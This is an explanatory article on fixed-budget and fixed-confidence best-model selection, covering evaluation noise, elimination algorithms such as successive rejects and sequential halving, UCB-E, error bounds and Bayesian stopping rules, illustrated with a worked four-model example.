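# Fixed-confidence and fixed-budget model selection: how each trades compute against reliability

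## What does each formulation fix, and what does it leave to chance?

Model selection means choosing the best-performing model from a set of candidates. The candidates may be different architectures, different settings of one training method, or finished language models from different companies. The choice is based on scores, such as accuracy on a test set or the share of benchmark questions answered correctly. These scores are noisy, so the highest scorer is not always the best model. Collecting more scores lowers the risk of a wrong choice but takes more computing time.

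Researchers have mostly posed this trade-off in one of two ways. In fixed-budget selection, the experimenter sets the number of scores to collect and tries to minimize the chance of a wrong choice. In fixed-confidence selection, the experimenter sets the largest acceptable chance of a wrong choice and tries to meet that limit with as few scores as possible.

Each evaluation here uses some compute and produces one noisy score. It can take a lot of compute (a complete training run, scored on one split of the data) or little (one model's answer to one benchmark item). A model's mean score, which nobody observes directly, is the average it would reach over infinitely many evaluations. The best model is the candidate with the highest mean.

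### Why a single score is not enough

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the training data. A number called the random seed controls these choices, so running the same code with different seeds produces different models. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026), an empirical study across several architectures and tasks, found that a model that looks superior with one seed may do significantly worse with another, and that rankings are unstable when the top performers are close. The train-test split, which divides a dataset into one part for training and another for scoring, adds more noise because an unrepresentative test set can raise one model's score and lower another's.

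Moss, Moore and colleagues (2019) showed in *FIESTA* how much the split can matter. They compared two named-entity recognisers, programs that mark the names of people, places and organisations in a text. The two differed only in how they represented the characters of each word. One used a convolutional network (CNN), and the other used an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network. They trained both on 150 random splits of the same data, with five seeds per split. Over all the runs, the LSTM version was better. Of three splits they singled out, the LSTM version did better on two and the CNN version on one, with five seeds per model on each split. A group using only that one split would have picked the wrong recogniser, and rerunning the comparison with fresh seeds would probably have confirmed the mistake. Reimers and Gurevych had already shown that changing the seed could change which of the two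 designs won. At the time, large language-processing competitions such as SemEval still scored every entrant on one predetermined split.

Someone comparing finished language models trains nothing, so training seeds and splits drop out. Two other sources of noise remain, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise arises because a language model samples its output and may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Data noise arises because a benchmark's questions are only a sample of the questions its makers could have written. The variances add up:

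> total variance = variance between questions of the model's expected score + average variance of its score on a given question

Data noise is easy to overlook because rerunning the benchmark never reveals it. In Wang's example, model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52, and both give the same answers on every run. If each question drawn has a 50% chance of being one that A gets right, A's total has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 questions, so the choice of questions alone could easily produce a lead of two.

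Reports disagree about whether data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, is larger than prediction noise, but much of the disagreement comes from the settings. In *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, three runs of one model with different seeds had a standard deviation below half a point on every task in the check. According to the accompanying analysis, that figure should not be used to compare models, because all three runs shared the same questions and the choice of questions is the dominant source of uncertainty. Wang, comparing pairs of models question by question, typically found prediction noise to be larger. But the VANTAGE-Bench runs suppressed most prediction noise by using greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next word. In Wang's measurements on the code benchmark CRUXEval, data noise dominated when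 the sampling temperature (how freely the model departs from its most probable output) was 0.2, and prediction noise dominated at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

Even nominally deterministic settings leave some variation. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, cites evidence that such variation can change model rankings. Long outputs allow more variation. In *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), models write whole web applications and another model grades them. A check on six applications attributed 73.5% to 92.5% of the variance to the model building something different from the same prompt, and the rest to the grader.

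Some rankings are still reliable. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a tournament between artifacts designed by models, replayed 21 champion artifacts on fresh seeds. The replay preserved 201 of 210 pairwise orderings, reversed seven and turned two into ties, and the top three kept their places. The variance check in *Vibe Code Bench* likewise supports the main ranking patterns and leaves only near-ties in doubt. Most of the compute needed for a reliable choice therefore goes into separating models that perform similarly.

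The experimenter must also decide which noise counts, because that determines what "best" means. Moss and colleagues define the best model as the one with the highest expected score over both splits and seeds. If only one particular set of questions matters, as in a driving-theory test whose questions are public, data noise is irrelevant and only prediction noise counts. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026) treat the benchmark as fixed in this way in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*. Running every model on every example would then identify the best model, and they aim to find it with fewer runs.

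### The two problems

*Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection* (Chick, Li and Hong, 2026) breaks a selection procedure into an allocation rule, which determines which model to evaluate next, a stopping rule, which determines when evaluation ends, and a selection rule, which then picks a model from the data. The selection rule usually picks the model with the highest observed average. The error probability is the chance that the chosen model is not the best one.

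Suppose there are N candidate models with unknown means, one of them strictly higher than the rest. The fixed-budget problem takes a number of evaluations T as given:

> Choose an allocation rule that minimises P(chosen model ≠ best model), using at most T evaluations.

The fixed-confidence problem takes a tolerated error probability δ as given, for example 0.05, which corresponds to a confidence level of 1 − δ = 95%:

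> Choose an allocation rule and a stopping rule that minimise the number of evaluations, subject to P(chosen model ≠ best model) ≤ δ.

With a fixed budget, the experimenter knows in advance how much compute the selection will use. Which model is selected depends partly on chance, and the probability of selecting the wrong one depends on the true means, which the experimenter does not know. The same budget T can be more than enough for one set of candidates and far too small for another.

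A fixed confidence level limits the error probability from the start but leaves the number of evaluations to chance. The number at which the procedure stops, its stopping time, varies between runs even with the same candidates, because early scores sometimes separate the models quickly and sometimes mislead. Over 500 repeats of one selection task, a procedure that Moss and colleagues tested stopped after anywhere from 27 to 518 evaluations. "Minimise the number of evaluations" can therefore mean different things. Some analyses minimise the average stopping time. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a number that the stopping time exceeds with probability at most δ.

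Jamieson and Nowak, in *Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting*, require the limit on error to hold whatever the true means are, so long as one model is strictly best. A procedure that meets this requirement is δ-correct. The requirement is strong because the procedure must work even when the two leading models are almost indistinguishable. Since it has no advance knowledge of how close they are, it must keep evaluating until the scores are strong enough evidence to keep the chance of a mistake within the limit. Under the definition that Balagopalan and colleagues use, a procedure that never stopped would also be δ-correct, since it would never return a wrong model, so procedures must also be judged by their stopping time.

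Only fixed-confidence selection has to certify its answer. Before stopping, the procedure must gather enough evidence to claim that the returned model is best with probability at least 1 − δ. A fixed-budget procedure only has to recommend a model. Moss and colleagues do phrase the fixed-budget goal as claiming the largest possible confidence level, but the algorithm they use returns a model, which may well be the right one, without a confidence figure.

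This difference leads to different mathematics. Hong, Fan and Luo (2020), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, relate fixed confidence to hypothesis testing, since the procedure tests whether each candidate beats all the others and has to limit the errors of those tests. They relate a fixed budget to dynamic programming, the optimisation of a sequence of decisions. The final choice is easy, because one can always take the candidate with the highest average when the budget runs out. The hard part is deciding at each stage which candidates to evaluate next. Moss and colleagues think that an algorithm designed for one problem will probably do well on the other, but that the best performance on each requires a subtly different algorithm.

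Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on more efficient benchmark evaluation, that fixed-budget methods redistribute the budget and do not reduce it. A method that stops early can reduce it, but by how much depends on the candidates, and comparing models that perform similarly may take almost the full benchmark.

### Gaps and difficulty

A model's gap is the best model's mean minus its own. Gaps largely determine how many evaluations a reliable choice needs. The average of n independent evaluations has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single evaluation. Telling two models apart requires a standard error that is small compared with the gap, so the number of evaluations needed is of order 1/gap², and halving the gap quadruples it.

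With more than two candidates, each inferior model has to fall behind the best one, and the usual measure of difficulty adds up the separate costs:

> H = sum, over all models except the best, of 1/gap²

Moss and colleagues cite a 2004 result by Mannor and Tsitsiklis that identifying the best model at confidence level 1 − δ takes at least on the order of H × log(1/δ) evaluations. Cutting the tolerated error from 10% to 1% only doubles log(1/δ), while halving a model's gap quadruples its term in H.

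The example from here on has four language models, A, B, C and D, with true accuracies of 0.80, 0.78, 0.70 and 0.60 on a very large pool of benchmark items. The experimenter doesn't know these accuracies. One evaluation means drawing an item at random, giving it to one model and scoring the answer right or wrong. The last column of the table uses a normal approximation to estimate how many items each model in a pair must answer for A to outscore its rival with 95% probability.

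| Model | True accuracy | Gap to A | 1/gap² | Items each, for A to win 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | – | – | – |
| B | 0.78 | 0.02 | 2,500 | about 2,240 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.10 | 100 | about 100 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.20 | 25 | about 27 |

The difficulty, H, depends much less here on the number of candidates than on how close the runner-up is. H is 2,500 + 100 + 25 = 2,625, and B accounts for 95% of it. Ten more models as weak as D would add only 250. If B's accuracy rose to 0.79, its gap would halve, H would climb to 10,125, and the head-to-head comparison with A would need about 8,800 items per model.

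H indicates only a scale, not a number of evaluations, because it leaves out constant factors and the variance of the scores. Definitions of H also differ slightly. *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, by Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, includes a term for the best model, using the smallest gap, which would make the total 5,125 in this example.

The example also ignores paired comparison, which real benchmarks allow: both models answer the same questions and are compared item by item. Pairing removes much of the data noise because models of similar ability tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that without pairing, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable at the 5% significance level. Pairing reduces this to about 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers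 reduces it to between 2 and 4.

An experimenter with a budget of 400 evaluations might give each of the four models 100 items. If B's true accuracy is 0.78, B then scores strictly higher than A about one time in three, so the procedure errs at least that often. If B's true accuracy is 0.70, the procedure chooses wrongly slightly less than one time in ten. The experimenter cannot tell which accuracy is the true one, and the fixed-budget procedure uses 400 evaluations in both cases. A fixed-confidence procedure with δ = 0.05 has to keep its error at or below 5% in both, so it can finish fairly soon when B's accuracy is 0.70 but must run for thousands of evaluations when it is 0.78. Both formulations count every wrong choice as equally bad, although returning B loses two points of accuracy and returning D loses twenty. Chick and colleagues describe a third formulation that puts a price on such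 losses.

### From grain yields to language models

Hong and colleagues trace the problem to agricultural and clinical experiments around 1950. Experimenters had tests for whether several grains gave the same mean yield, but when a test rejected equality, they also wanted to know which grain was best. Stephens (2022), in *Pure Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, credits Robert Bechhofer's 1954 paper with the shift from detecting differences to choosing the best candidate. Bechhofer looked for the smallest number of samples per candidate that would identify the highest mean with high probability, provided that the best candidate led by at least a margin the experimenter set. Researchers in the field that followed, ranking and selection, call candidates "alternatives" and fixed confidence "fixed precision".

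In Bechhofer's original setting, the two formulations hardly differ. Chick and colleagues note that when all the variances are known and equal, each total sample size corresponds to exactly one guaranteed error level, so a procedure for either problem converts directly into a procedure for the other. Adaptive sampling made this correspondence less direct. Stephens credits the first truly adaptive procedure to Edward Paulson, whose 1964 work eliminated candidates in stages as the data came in.

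Machine learning researchers took up elimination in the 1990s and called it racing. In *Hoeffding Races*, Maron and Moore tested all candidate models on one randomly chosen data point after another and kept an interval around each model's estimated error rate. They discarded a model as soon as the lower end of its interval was above the upper end of the best model's interval. On a robot-control problem with 95 candidates, racing needed 15,637 tests, compared with 92,340 for a full comparison, and left six models at the end. On a problem about pool shots, 75 of the 95 candidates survived and racing saved about a tenth of the tests. Racing is close to fixed-confidence selection, except that it can run out of data with several models left.

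The term best-arm identification comes from research on multi-armed bandits, in which each "arm" is an option that gives random rewards. The usual goal in that research is to maximize total reward during play, but in best-arm identification only the final recommendation counts. Stephens dates the modern work to a 2002 paper by Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour. According to Jamieson and Nowak, that paper's elimination procedure comes within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound on the number of evaluations. In 2010 Audibert and colleagues studied the fixed-budget version and contrasted it with racing. *Large Deviations in Ranking and Selection* (2026) treats best-arm identification and ranking and selection as one problem under two names. But Hong and colleagues observe that bandit researchers usually assume bounded scores or scores with thin tails, while ranking and selection researchers usually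 assume normally distributed scores with unknown variances.

Moss and colleagues applied these methods to choosing language-processing models in 2019. They believed they were the first to use bandits to make model selection more efficient and reliable, a claim that holds only if racing methods are excluded. More recent work applies the same ideas to large language models, where every answer costs money. Tolochinsky and colleagues choose which model to run on which benchmark example and predict the missing scores from those already collected. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) fixes the confidence level and minimises the total price of the queries, since some models cost far more to query than others.

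## How does a fixed-budget procedure spend its evaluations?

The simplest way to spend a budget of T evaluations is to split it equally among the N models and choose the one with the highest average. In the four-model example above, a budget of 8,000 gives each model 2,000 items. The difference between A's and B's observed accuracies then has a standard error of

> √((0.80 × 0.20 + 0.78 × 0.22) / 2,000) ≈ 0.0129

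A's true lead of 0.02 is 1.55 standard errors, so under the normal approximation B outscores A in about 6% of runs. C and D practically never win, because even C trails A by more than seven standard errors. Half the budget still goes to these two models, though a few hundred items each would have ruled them out. Had the experimenter known to test only A and B, each could have had 4,000 items, and the error would have fallen to 1.4%.

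Equal allocation can be very wasteful on real benchmarks too. In *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2025) found that on some datasets it had to cover at least 90% of all model-item pairs before it reliably picked the best candidate. But equal allocation is hard to beat with only two candidates, because a procedure can't save evaluations by dropping clearly weak models early.

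### Dropping models in stages

Successive rejects, which Audibert and colleagues introduced, removes one model at a time. It divides the budget into N − 1 phases. In each phase it evaluates all the remaining models equally often, and at the end it drops the one with the lowest average so far. The last model left is the choice. By the end of phase k, each remaining model has had

> n_k = (T − N) / (L × (N + 1 − k)) evaluations, rounded up, where L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

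For four models, L is 1.58. With T = 8,000, successive rejects drops one model once each has been evaluated on 1,263 items, drops another once the remaining three have reached 1,684 items each, and chooses between the last two at 2,526 each. In a typical run, it drops D first and C second. It then picks the wrong model between A and B about 4% of the time.

Sequential halving (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013, *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*) drops models faster. It runs about log₂ N rounds and gives each an equal share of the budget. Each round splits its share equally among the remaining models, then drops the worse half. With four models and a budget of 8,000 evaluations, there are two rounds of 4,000. Each model answers 1,000 items in the first round, and each of the two survivors answers 2,000 more in the second. Moss and colleagues, who used sequential halving for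 fixed-budget model selection, point out that the last two models get several times as many evaluations as those dropped first. They get three times as many with four candidates and seven times as many with eight.

If the experimenter keeps the first-round scores, the final comparison between A and B uses 3,000 items each. The standard error falls to 0.0105 and the error probability to about 2.9%. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (Lalitha, Kalantari and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that computes each round's averages from that round's scores alone. This keeps the rounds statistically independent, which simplifies the proofs, but the final comparison then uses only 2,000 items each, as under equal allocation, and the error probability returns to 6%.

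| Procedure, T = 8,000 | Items for A and B | Items for C | Items for D | Chance that B beats A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 2,000 each | 2,000 | 2,000 | 6.0% |
| Successive rejects | 2,526 each | 1,684 | 1,263 | 4.0% |
| Sequential halving, all scores kept | 3,000 each | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| Sequential halving, earlier scores discarded | 3,000 each, 2,000 of them used at the end | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.0% |
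| A and B only (needs advance knowledge) | 4,000 each | 0 | 0 | 1.4% |

The version that discards earlier evaluations only ties with equal allocation here because there are four candidates. With 64, its final round would give each finalist a twelfth of the budget, whereas equal allocation would give each model a sixty-fourth. Still, when evaluations take a lot of compute, there is little reason to discard any.

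Both elimination methods fix their phases in advance and round the number of evaluations per model, which can leave much of a small budget unused. In *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025), a budget of 50,000 trials spread over 1,085 games left 46 trials for each game, and sequential halving used only about 54% of the total. Standard sequential halving also draws items separately for each model. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (2026), which searches large collections of models under a fixed query budget, warns that one model may then get easy items and another hard ones. Evaluating all the remaining models on the same items avoids this.

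Lalitha and colleagues' variant of sequential halving gives more of each round's evaluations to models with noisier scores, so that all the averages are about equally precise when the weaker models are eliminated. It beat earlier algorithms in most of their tests. In the running example the gain would be small, because the variance of a right-or-wrong answer rises only from 0.16 for A to 0.24 for D. The gain could be larger for training runs, where some designs are much more sensitive to the random seed than others.

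### When the best model goes out early

An elimination procedure has the least evidence when it makes its first cut. Suppose the 8,000 evaluations had to cover 64 models: A, with its accuracy of 0.80, and 63 rivals at 0.70. Sequential halving now needs six rounds, and the first gives each model only 20 items. A typical rival answers 14 correctly. A answers 13 or fewer about 9% of the time, which almost always puts it in the lower half. The procedure then drops A and cannot correct the mistake, because it spends the other five rounds evaluating only inferior models.

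Successive rejects can also eliminate models too early. Imbens, Qin and Wager (2025), in *Admissibility of Completely Randomized Trials*, note that equal allocation outperforms successive rejects when all the inferior models are equally good. In that case, early eliminations don't save evaluations that would have gone to hopeless candidates, and each one risks dropping the best model.

They also give designs that avoid the problem. The simplest spends a fraction N/(2(N − 1)) of the budget on all the models, drops only the worst, shares the rest equally among the others and chooses a model using the pooled scores from both rounds. With at least three models and normally distributed scores of equal variance, its expected loss as the budget grows falls at a faster exponential rate than under equal allocation, whatever the true means are. The gain can be modest. In the running example, this design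 gives A and B about 2,220 items each and picks the wrong model about 5% of the time, compared with 4% for successive rejects.

Another remedy is to let dropped models return. *Halve-Then-Greedy* (Li, Jun and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that spends up to a third of the budget on a first batch split equally among the models, and up to another third on further halving rounds. It spends the remainder one evaluation at a time on whichever model currently looks most likely to exceed a target score. Every model is eligible for this last phase, including those dropped earlier, and all earlier scores count. But the procedure is designed to find a model that is demonstrably above the target, which need not be the best one.

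### UCB-E and its exploration parameter

UCB-E, which Audibert and colleagues proposed alongside successive rejects, never formally drops a model. The name stands for upper confidence bound exploration. After each evaluation it computes an optimistic score for every model,

> observed average + √(a / number of evaluations so far)

and evaluates the model whose optimistic score is highest. When the budget runs out, it returns the model with the highest observed average. The added term is large for a model with few evaluations and shrinks as they accumulate, so a weak model soon stops attracting any. Zhou and colleagues apply the method to language models by giving the selected model a random benchmark item that it has not yet answered. As Ling and colleagues note, this version assumes a fixed table of scores, so it ignores prediction noise.

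The user has to set a, the exploration parameter. Audibert and colleagues prove their best guarantee for

> a = (25/36) × (T − N) / H

where H is their version of the difficulty, 5,125 in the running example, so a comes to 1.08. If every observed average equalled the true accuracy, UCB-E would then give A about 6,870 items, B 1,020, C 85 and D 24. Making a ten times larger would change the split to roughly 4,900, 2,410, 500 and 180, and as a grows without limit the split becomes equal.

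If a is too low, UCB-E can stop evaluating a model because of an unlucky start. Suppose the user overestimates H and picks a = 0.1, and A answers only 12 of its first 20 items correctly. A score that low or lower has a probability of about 3%. A's optimistic score is then 0.60 + √(0.1/20), or 0.67. B's stays near or above 0.78 however many items it answers, so UCB-E never returns to A to correct its low average. With a = 1.08, the same start would give A an optimistic score of 0.83. B's optimistic score would drop below that after about 390 items, and UCB-E would then evaluate A again.

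An underestimate of H has the opposite effect. It makes a too large, so the procedure spends too much on weak models. The right setting depends on the gaps, which the experimenter is running the procedure to discover. Audibert and colleagues considered estimating H during the run. They could not prove that this achieves the same error rate and doubted that it does in general, since a misleading start would distort the estimate too. But an adaptive version beat successive rejects in all seven of their simulated problems. It updates its estimate of H at the points where successive rejects would drop a model. *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2023) reports that elimination methods perform better numerically than the other main class of fixed-budget algorithms and have the best guarantees for individual problems. Elimination methods also have no parameter that depends on H.

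### What the error bounds promise

For all these procedures, the error probability falls exponentially as the budget grows. Under equal allocation, the exponent is proportional to T × (smallest gap)² / N, as if every rival were as close as the runner-up. The adaptive procedures replace N / (smallest gap)² with a measure of difficulty that is smaller when some rivals are far behind the best model. For the elimination methods, this measure is H₂, the largest value of rank divided by squared gap among the inferior models, where the best model has rank 1. In the example, B gives the largest value, with rank 2 and a gap of 0.02, so H₂ is 2 / 0.0004 = 5,000. H₂ and H never differ by more than a factor logarithmic in N.

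The proof for successive rejects is short. In phase k, at least one of the k worst models is still in the running. To lose its place, the best model must score no higher than one of those k models, all of which trail it by at least the gap of the model ranked N + 1 − k. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages of bounded scores stray from their means, this has a probability of at most k × exp(−n_k × gap²). The phase lengths make n_k proportional to 1/(N + 1 − k), so the exponent is at least (T − N)/(L × H₂) in every phase. Adding up the phases gives

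> P(error) ≤ N(N − 1)/2 × exp(−(T − N) / (L × H₂))

Balagopalan and colleagues find the required budget by setting a bound of the form F × exp(−T/H) equal to the tolerated error δ and solving for T, which gives T = H × ln(F/δ). For successive rejects with four models and δ = 0.05, the budget is 4 + 1.58 × 5,000 × ln(6/0.05), or about 37,900 evaluations. The next table gives the budgets for the other two methods, using the sequential halving bound that Lalitha and colleagues quote from Karnin and colleagues.

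| Procedure | Upper bound on the error probability | Value at T = 8,000 | Budget for a bound of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive rejects | N(N − 1)/2 × exp(−(T − N)/(L × H₂)) | 2.2 | about 37,900 |
| Sequential halving | 3 log₂ N × exp(−T/(8 × H₂ × log₂ N)) | 5.4 | about 383,000 |
| UCB-E, with the best a | 2TN × exp(−(T − N)/(18 × H)) | about 58,700 | about 1.8 million |

At T = 8,000 all three bounds are above 1 and therefore uninformative, although the actual error of the elimination methods is a few per cent. By the normal approximation, successive rejects needs about 7,100 evaluations for a 5% error, less than a fifth of the number its bound requires. Sequential halving needs about 9,000 if it discards earlier scores and 6,000 if it keeps them. The bounds have to hold for every possible set of means and all kinds of bounded scores, so their constants are conservative. They show how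 the error scales with the budget and the gaps, but they are too loose for choosing a particular budget or for ranking the three procedures by the last column.

The scaling is close to the best possible. Audibert and colleagues prove that any procedure has an error of at least about exp(−cT/H₂) for some arrangement of the models, where c depends on how close the accuracies come to 0 or 1. This holds even if the experimenter knows the list of accuracies and only has to match them to the models.

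*Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (Goldberger, 2026) compares adaptive algorithms with an oracle that knows the models' mean scores and fixes the best share of evaluations for each model in advance. With three or more models, every algorithm's error probability falls more slowly than the oracle's on some set of means as the budget grows, because different sets of means call for heavy sampling of different models and no single allocation suits them all. For four models with normally distributed scores of equal variance, the paper's formula implies that on some problems an algorithm needs about 31% more evaluations than the oracle to reach the same very small error probability.

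The more serious difficulty is that every bound in the table contains H or H₂, which depend on the unknown gaps, so the user cannot calculate the achieved confidence from them. If B's accuracy were 0.70 instead of 0.78, H₂ would be only 300, and the bound for successive rejects at T = 8,000 would fall from 2.2 to about 3 × 10⁻⁷. H also varies widely across real candidate sets. Zhou and colleagues could calculate it for six sets because they already had all the scores, and the values ranged from 966 for 154 language models on AlpacaEval to 107,445 for 205 prompts on a set of school mathematics problems. Removing the clear winner, GPT-4 Turbo, raised the AlpacaEval figure to 4,462.

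Putting the observed gaps into the formula does not solve the problem. After sequential halving with all scores kept, the observed lead of A over B has a standard error of about one point. If the true lead is two points, the observed lead could easily be one point, which would give an H₂ of 20,000, or three points, which would give about 2,200.

One kind of guarantee can be computed without knowing the gaps. According to *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022), the probability that sequential halving returns a model more than ε below the best is at most 3 log₂ N × exp(−ε²T/(32 N log₂ N)). For four models and 8,000 evaluations, however, this only guarantees with 95% confidence that the chosen model is within 39 percentage points of the best, which rules out none of them because all four are within 20 points of each other.

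### What the experimenter can report

*BARS* (2026), which studies sampling rules that can end without an answer, points out that equal allocation and the elimination methods always return one. But the experimenter can still analyse the scores after the budget is spent.

One option is to report the posterior probability that the chosen model is best. Suppose sequential halving finishes with A at 79.5% and B at 78.5% on 3,000 items each. With a flat prior and normally distributed averages, the probability that A is truly better is about 83%. If the scores had been 80% and 77%, it would have been 99.8%. Unlike the error bounds, this probability depends on the scores observed in the run. The calculation can ignore the allocation rule, because the rule used only scores that are already in the data to choose each evaluation. The result still depends on the prior and the noise model, so it may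 be unreliable if either is wrong.

Li and colleagues design their procedure around this kind of report. The procedure succeeds if, when the budget is spent, some model has a posterior probability of at least 1 − δ that its mean exceeds the target. They bound the probability that it fails. The user chooses how high the posterior probability must be, but cannot be sure that any model will reach it, since that depends on the unknown means. Even when a model does reach it, its true mean may not be above the target.

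Adaptive sampling makes a model's simple average a biased estimate of its accuracy. Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020), in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, worked out the direction of this bias for sequential halving. Over all runs, a model's average tends to be too low. A model that scores low by chance gets dropped and keeps its low average, while one that scores high by chance goes on to further rounds, which tend to bring its average back toward its true accuracy. In the runs that a model wins, its average tends to be too high, because good luck helped it win.

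In the running example, this second bias makes the reported scores most misleading when the wrong model wins. When A wins, its average is only about 0.03 points too high under the normal approximation. In the 3% of runs where B wins, B's average is about 79.2% instead of 78%, and A's is about 78.8% instead of 80%. Shin and colleagues note that the corrections available at the time mostly adjusted for adaptive sampling and ignored the selection of a winner. In 2025, Imbens and colleagues still listed valid p-values for their own elimination designs as an open problem.

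A simple way to get a valid interval is to use only the last batch of data. *Optimal Conditional Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2023) confirms that this interval has the right coverage as long as the earlier batches alone determined which quantity to estimate. The difference between the two finalists in sequential halving meets this condition because the first round determined the finalists. If each finalist is evaluated on 2,000 items in the final round, the 95% interval for A's lead over B is the observed difference plus or minus 2.5 points. This interval would lie entirely above zero in only about a third of runs, even though the procedure picks A in about 97% of them.

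The winner's measured accuracy is subject to selection bias, because the last round's results were used in choosing the winner. To report an unbiased figure, the experimenter has to hold back part of the budget and test the chosen model on fresh items.

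## How does a Bayesian stopping rule reach a confidence level?

After a fixed-budget run, the experimenter can calculate the posterior probability that the chosen model is best. A Bayesian stopping rule calculates the same probability while evaluation is still under way and ends the run once it is high enough. The procedure that Moss and colleagues use for fixed-confidence model selection has five steps:

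1. Choose a prior, a probability distribution for each model's mean score before any data come in.
2. Evaluate every model a few times.
3. Use Bayes' rule to turn the prior and the scores so far into a posterior, which describes the remaining uncertainty about each mean.
4. Compute each model's posterior probability of being best.
5. If the largest of these probabilities exceeds 1 − δ, stop and return that model. Otherwise evaluate one more model and go back to step 3.

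With δ = 0.05, the run ends when one model's probability passes 95%. Two models can't pass it at the same time, because the probabilities add up to 1.

Looking at the data after every evaluation would invalidate an ordinary significance test, since each look is another chance of a false positive. The posterior probability, however, depends only on the prior, the noise model and the scores, so the number of looks does not affect it. Eckman and Henderson (2022) rely on this idea, called the Stopping Rule Principle, in *Posterior-Based Stopping Rules for Bayesian Ranking-and-Selection Procedures*, though they note that statisticians disagree about it. The principle also leaves the experimenter free to choose the allocation rule. It does not guarantee that runs which stop at a posterior probability of 95% are right 95% of the time for every set of true means.

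### Right-or-wrong answers

When one evaluation is one benchmark item, the unknown mean is the model's accuracy. A common prior treats every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the model then gives s right answers and f wrong ones, the probability of those answers at accuracy p is proportional to

> p^s × (1 − p)^f

Because the prior is flat, the posterior after s right answers and f wrong ones is a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1, and its mean is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). Each right answer adds 1 to the first parameter, and each wrong answer adds 1 to the second. The posterior also works with very little data. A model that has answered three items out of three has a Beta(4, 1) posterior with a mean of 0.8, whereas a variance estimated from three identical scores would be zero.

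Suppose models A and B from the running example have each answered 500 items, with observed accuracies of 0.80 and 0.78. A's posterior is Beta(401, 101) and B's is Beta(391, 111). The difference between the two accuracies has a posterior mean of 0.0199 and a standard deviation of 0.0257, so the probability that A is better is about 0.78. If the observed accuracies stay the same, this probability reaches 0.95 near 2,250 items each and 0.99 near 4,500. Models C and D hardly matter by then, since even at 500 items, C with an observed accuracy of 0.70 would have about one chance in 8,000 of being better than A.

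If A led by five points after 500 items per model, the probability that A is better would be 0.97 and the run would end early. If A's true lead is two points, its observed lead at that stage is five points or more about one time in eight.

### Scores with unknown variance

When each evaluation is a complete training run, the experimenter rarely knows how much scores vary between seeds and splits, and the variation may differ between models. Moss and colleagues therefore assume that each model's scores follow a normal distribution with its own unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, and use a flat prior for both.

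Let n be the number of scores a model has so far (T_m in their notation), x̄ their average, and S the sum of their squared deviations from that average. The probability density of the scores is proportional to

> σ^(−n) × exp(−(S + n(μ − x̄)²) / (2σ²))

Only μ matters for the choice of model. Integrating over all values of σ leaves a posterior for μ proportional to

> (1 + n(μ − x̄)²/S)^(−(n − 1)/2)

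This is a Student t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. A t distribution with ν degrees of freedom has the exponent −(ν + 1)/2, so here ν = n − 2. After rescaling, the result is the formula that Moss and colleagues take from Honda and Takemura (2013), in *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors*:

> √(n(n − 2)/S) × (μ − x̄) has a t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom

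Under this formula, each model needs at least three evaluations for its posterior to be a valid probability distribution. Far from the average, the posterior falls off like 1/|μ − x̄|^(n − 1). With two scores, this is 1/|μ − x̄|, and the area under the curve is infinite. With three scores, it is 1/|μ − x̄|^2, and the area is finite. That posterior has one degree of freedom and very heavy tails, so three scores alone seldom justify much confidence.

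S in the formula must be the sum of squared deviations, as Honda and Takemura define it. Moss and colleagues call S the sample variance, which is actually S/(n − 1). Using the sample variance instead of S would make the posterior too narrow by a factor of √(n − 1). Suppose two models have ten runs each, both with a standard deviation of two points, and one model leads by one point. The correct formula gives a probability of about 83% that the leader is better. Using the sample variance would give about 99%, and a rule with δ = 0.05 would stop immediately.

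The prior matters most when there are few scores. Branke, Chick and Schmidt, in *Selecting a Selection Procedure*, use a different uninformative prior, which gives n − 1 degrees of freedom. After three scores with a standard deviation of two points, their posterior gives a 5% chance that the true mean is more than 3.4 points above the sample average. With the flat prior on σ, that 5% limit is 10.3 points. After ten scores with the same standard deviation, both limits round to 1.2 points.

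Moss and colleagues chose the flat prior partly because Honda and Takemura had shown that it encourages exploration. But that result concerns a different goal, maximising total reward during play. The prior that Branke and colleagues use does worse on that goal because of enormous losses in a few rare runs. Honda and Takemura expect that prior to work well when the aim is to be right with high probability.

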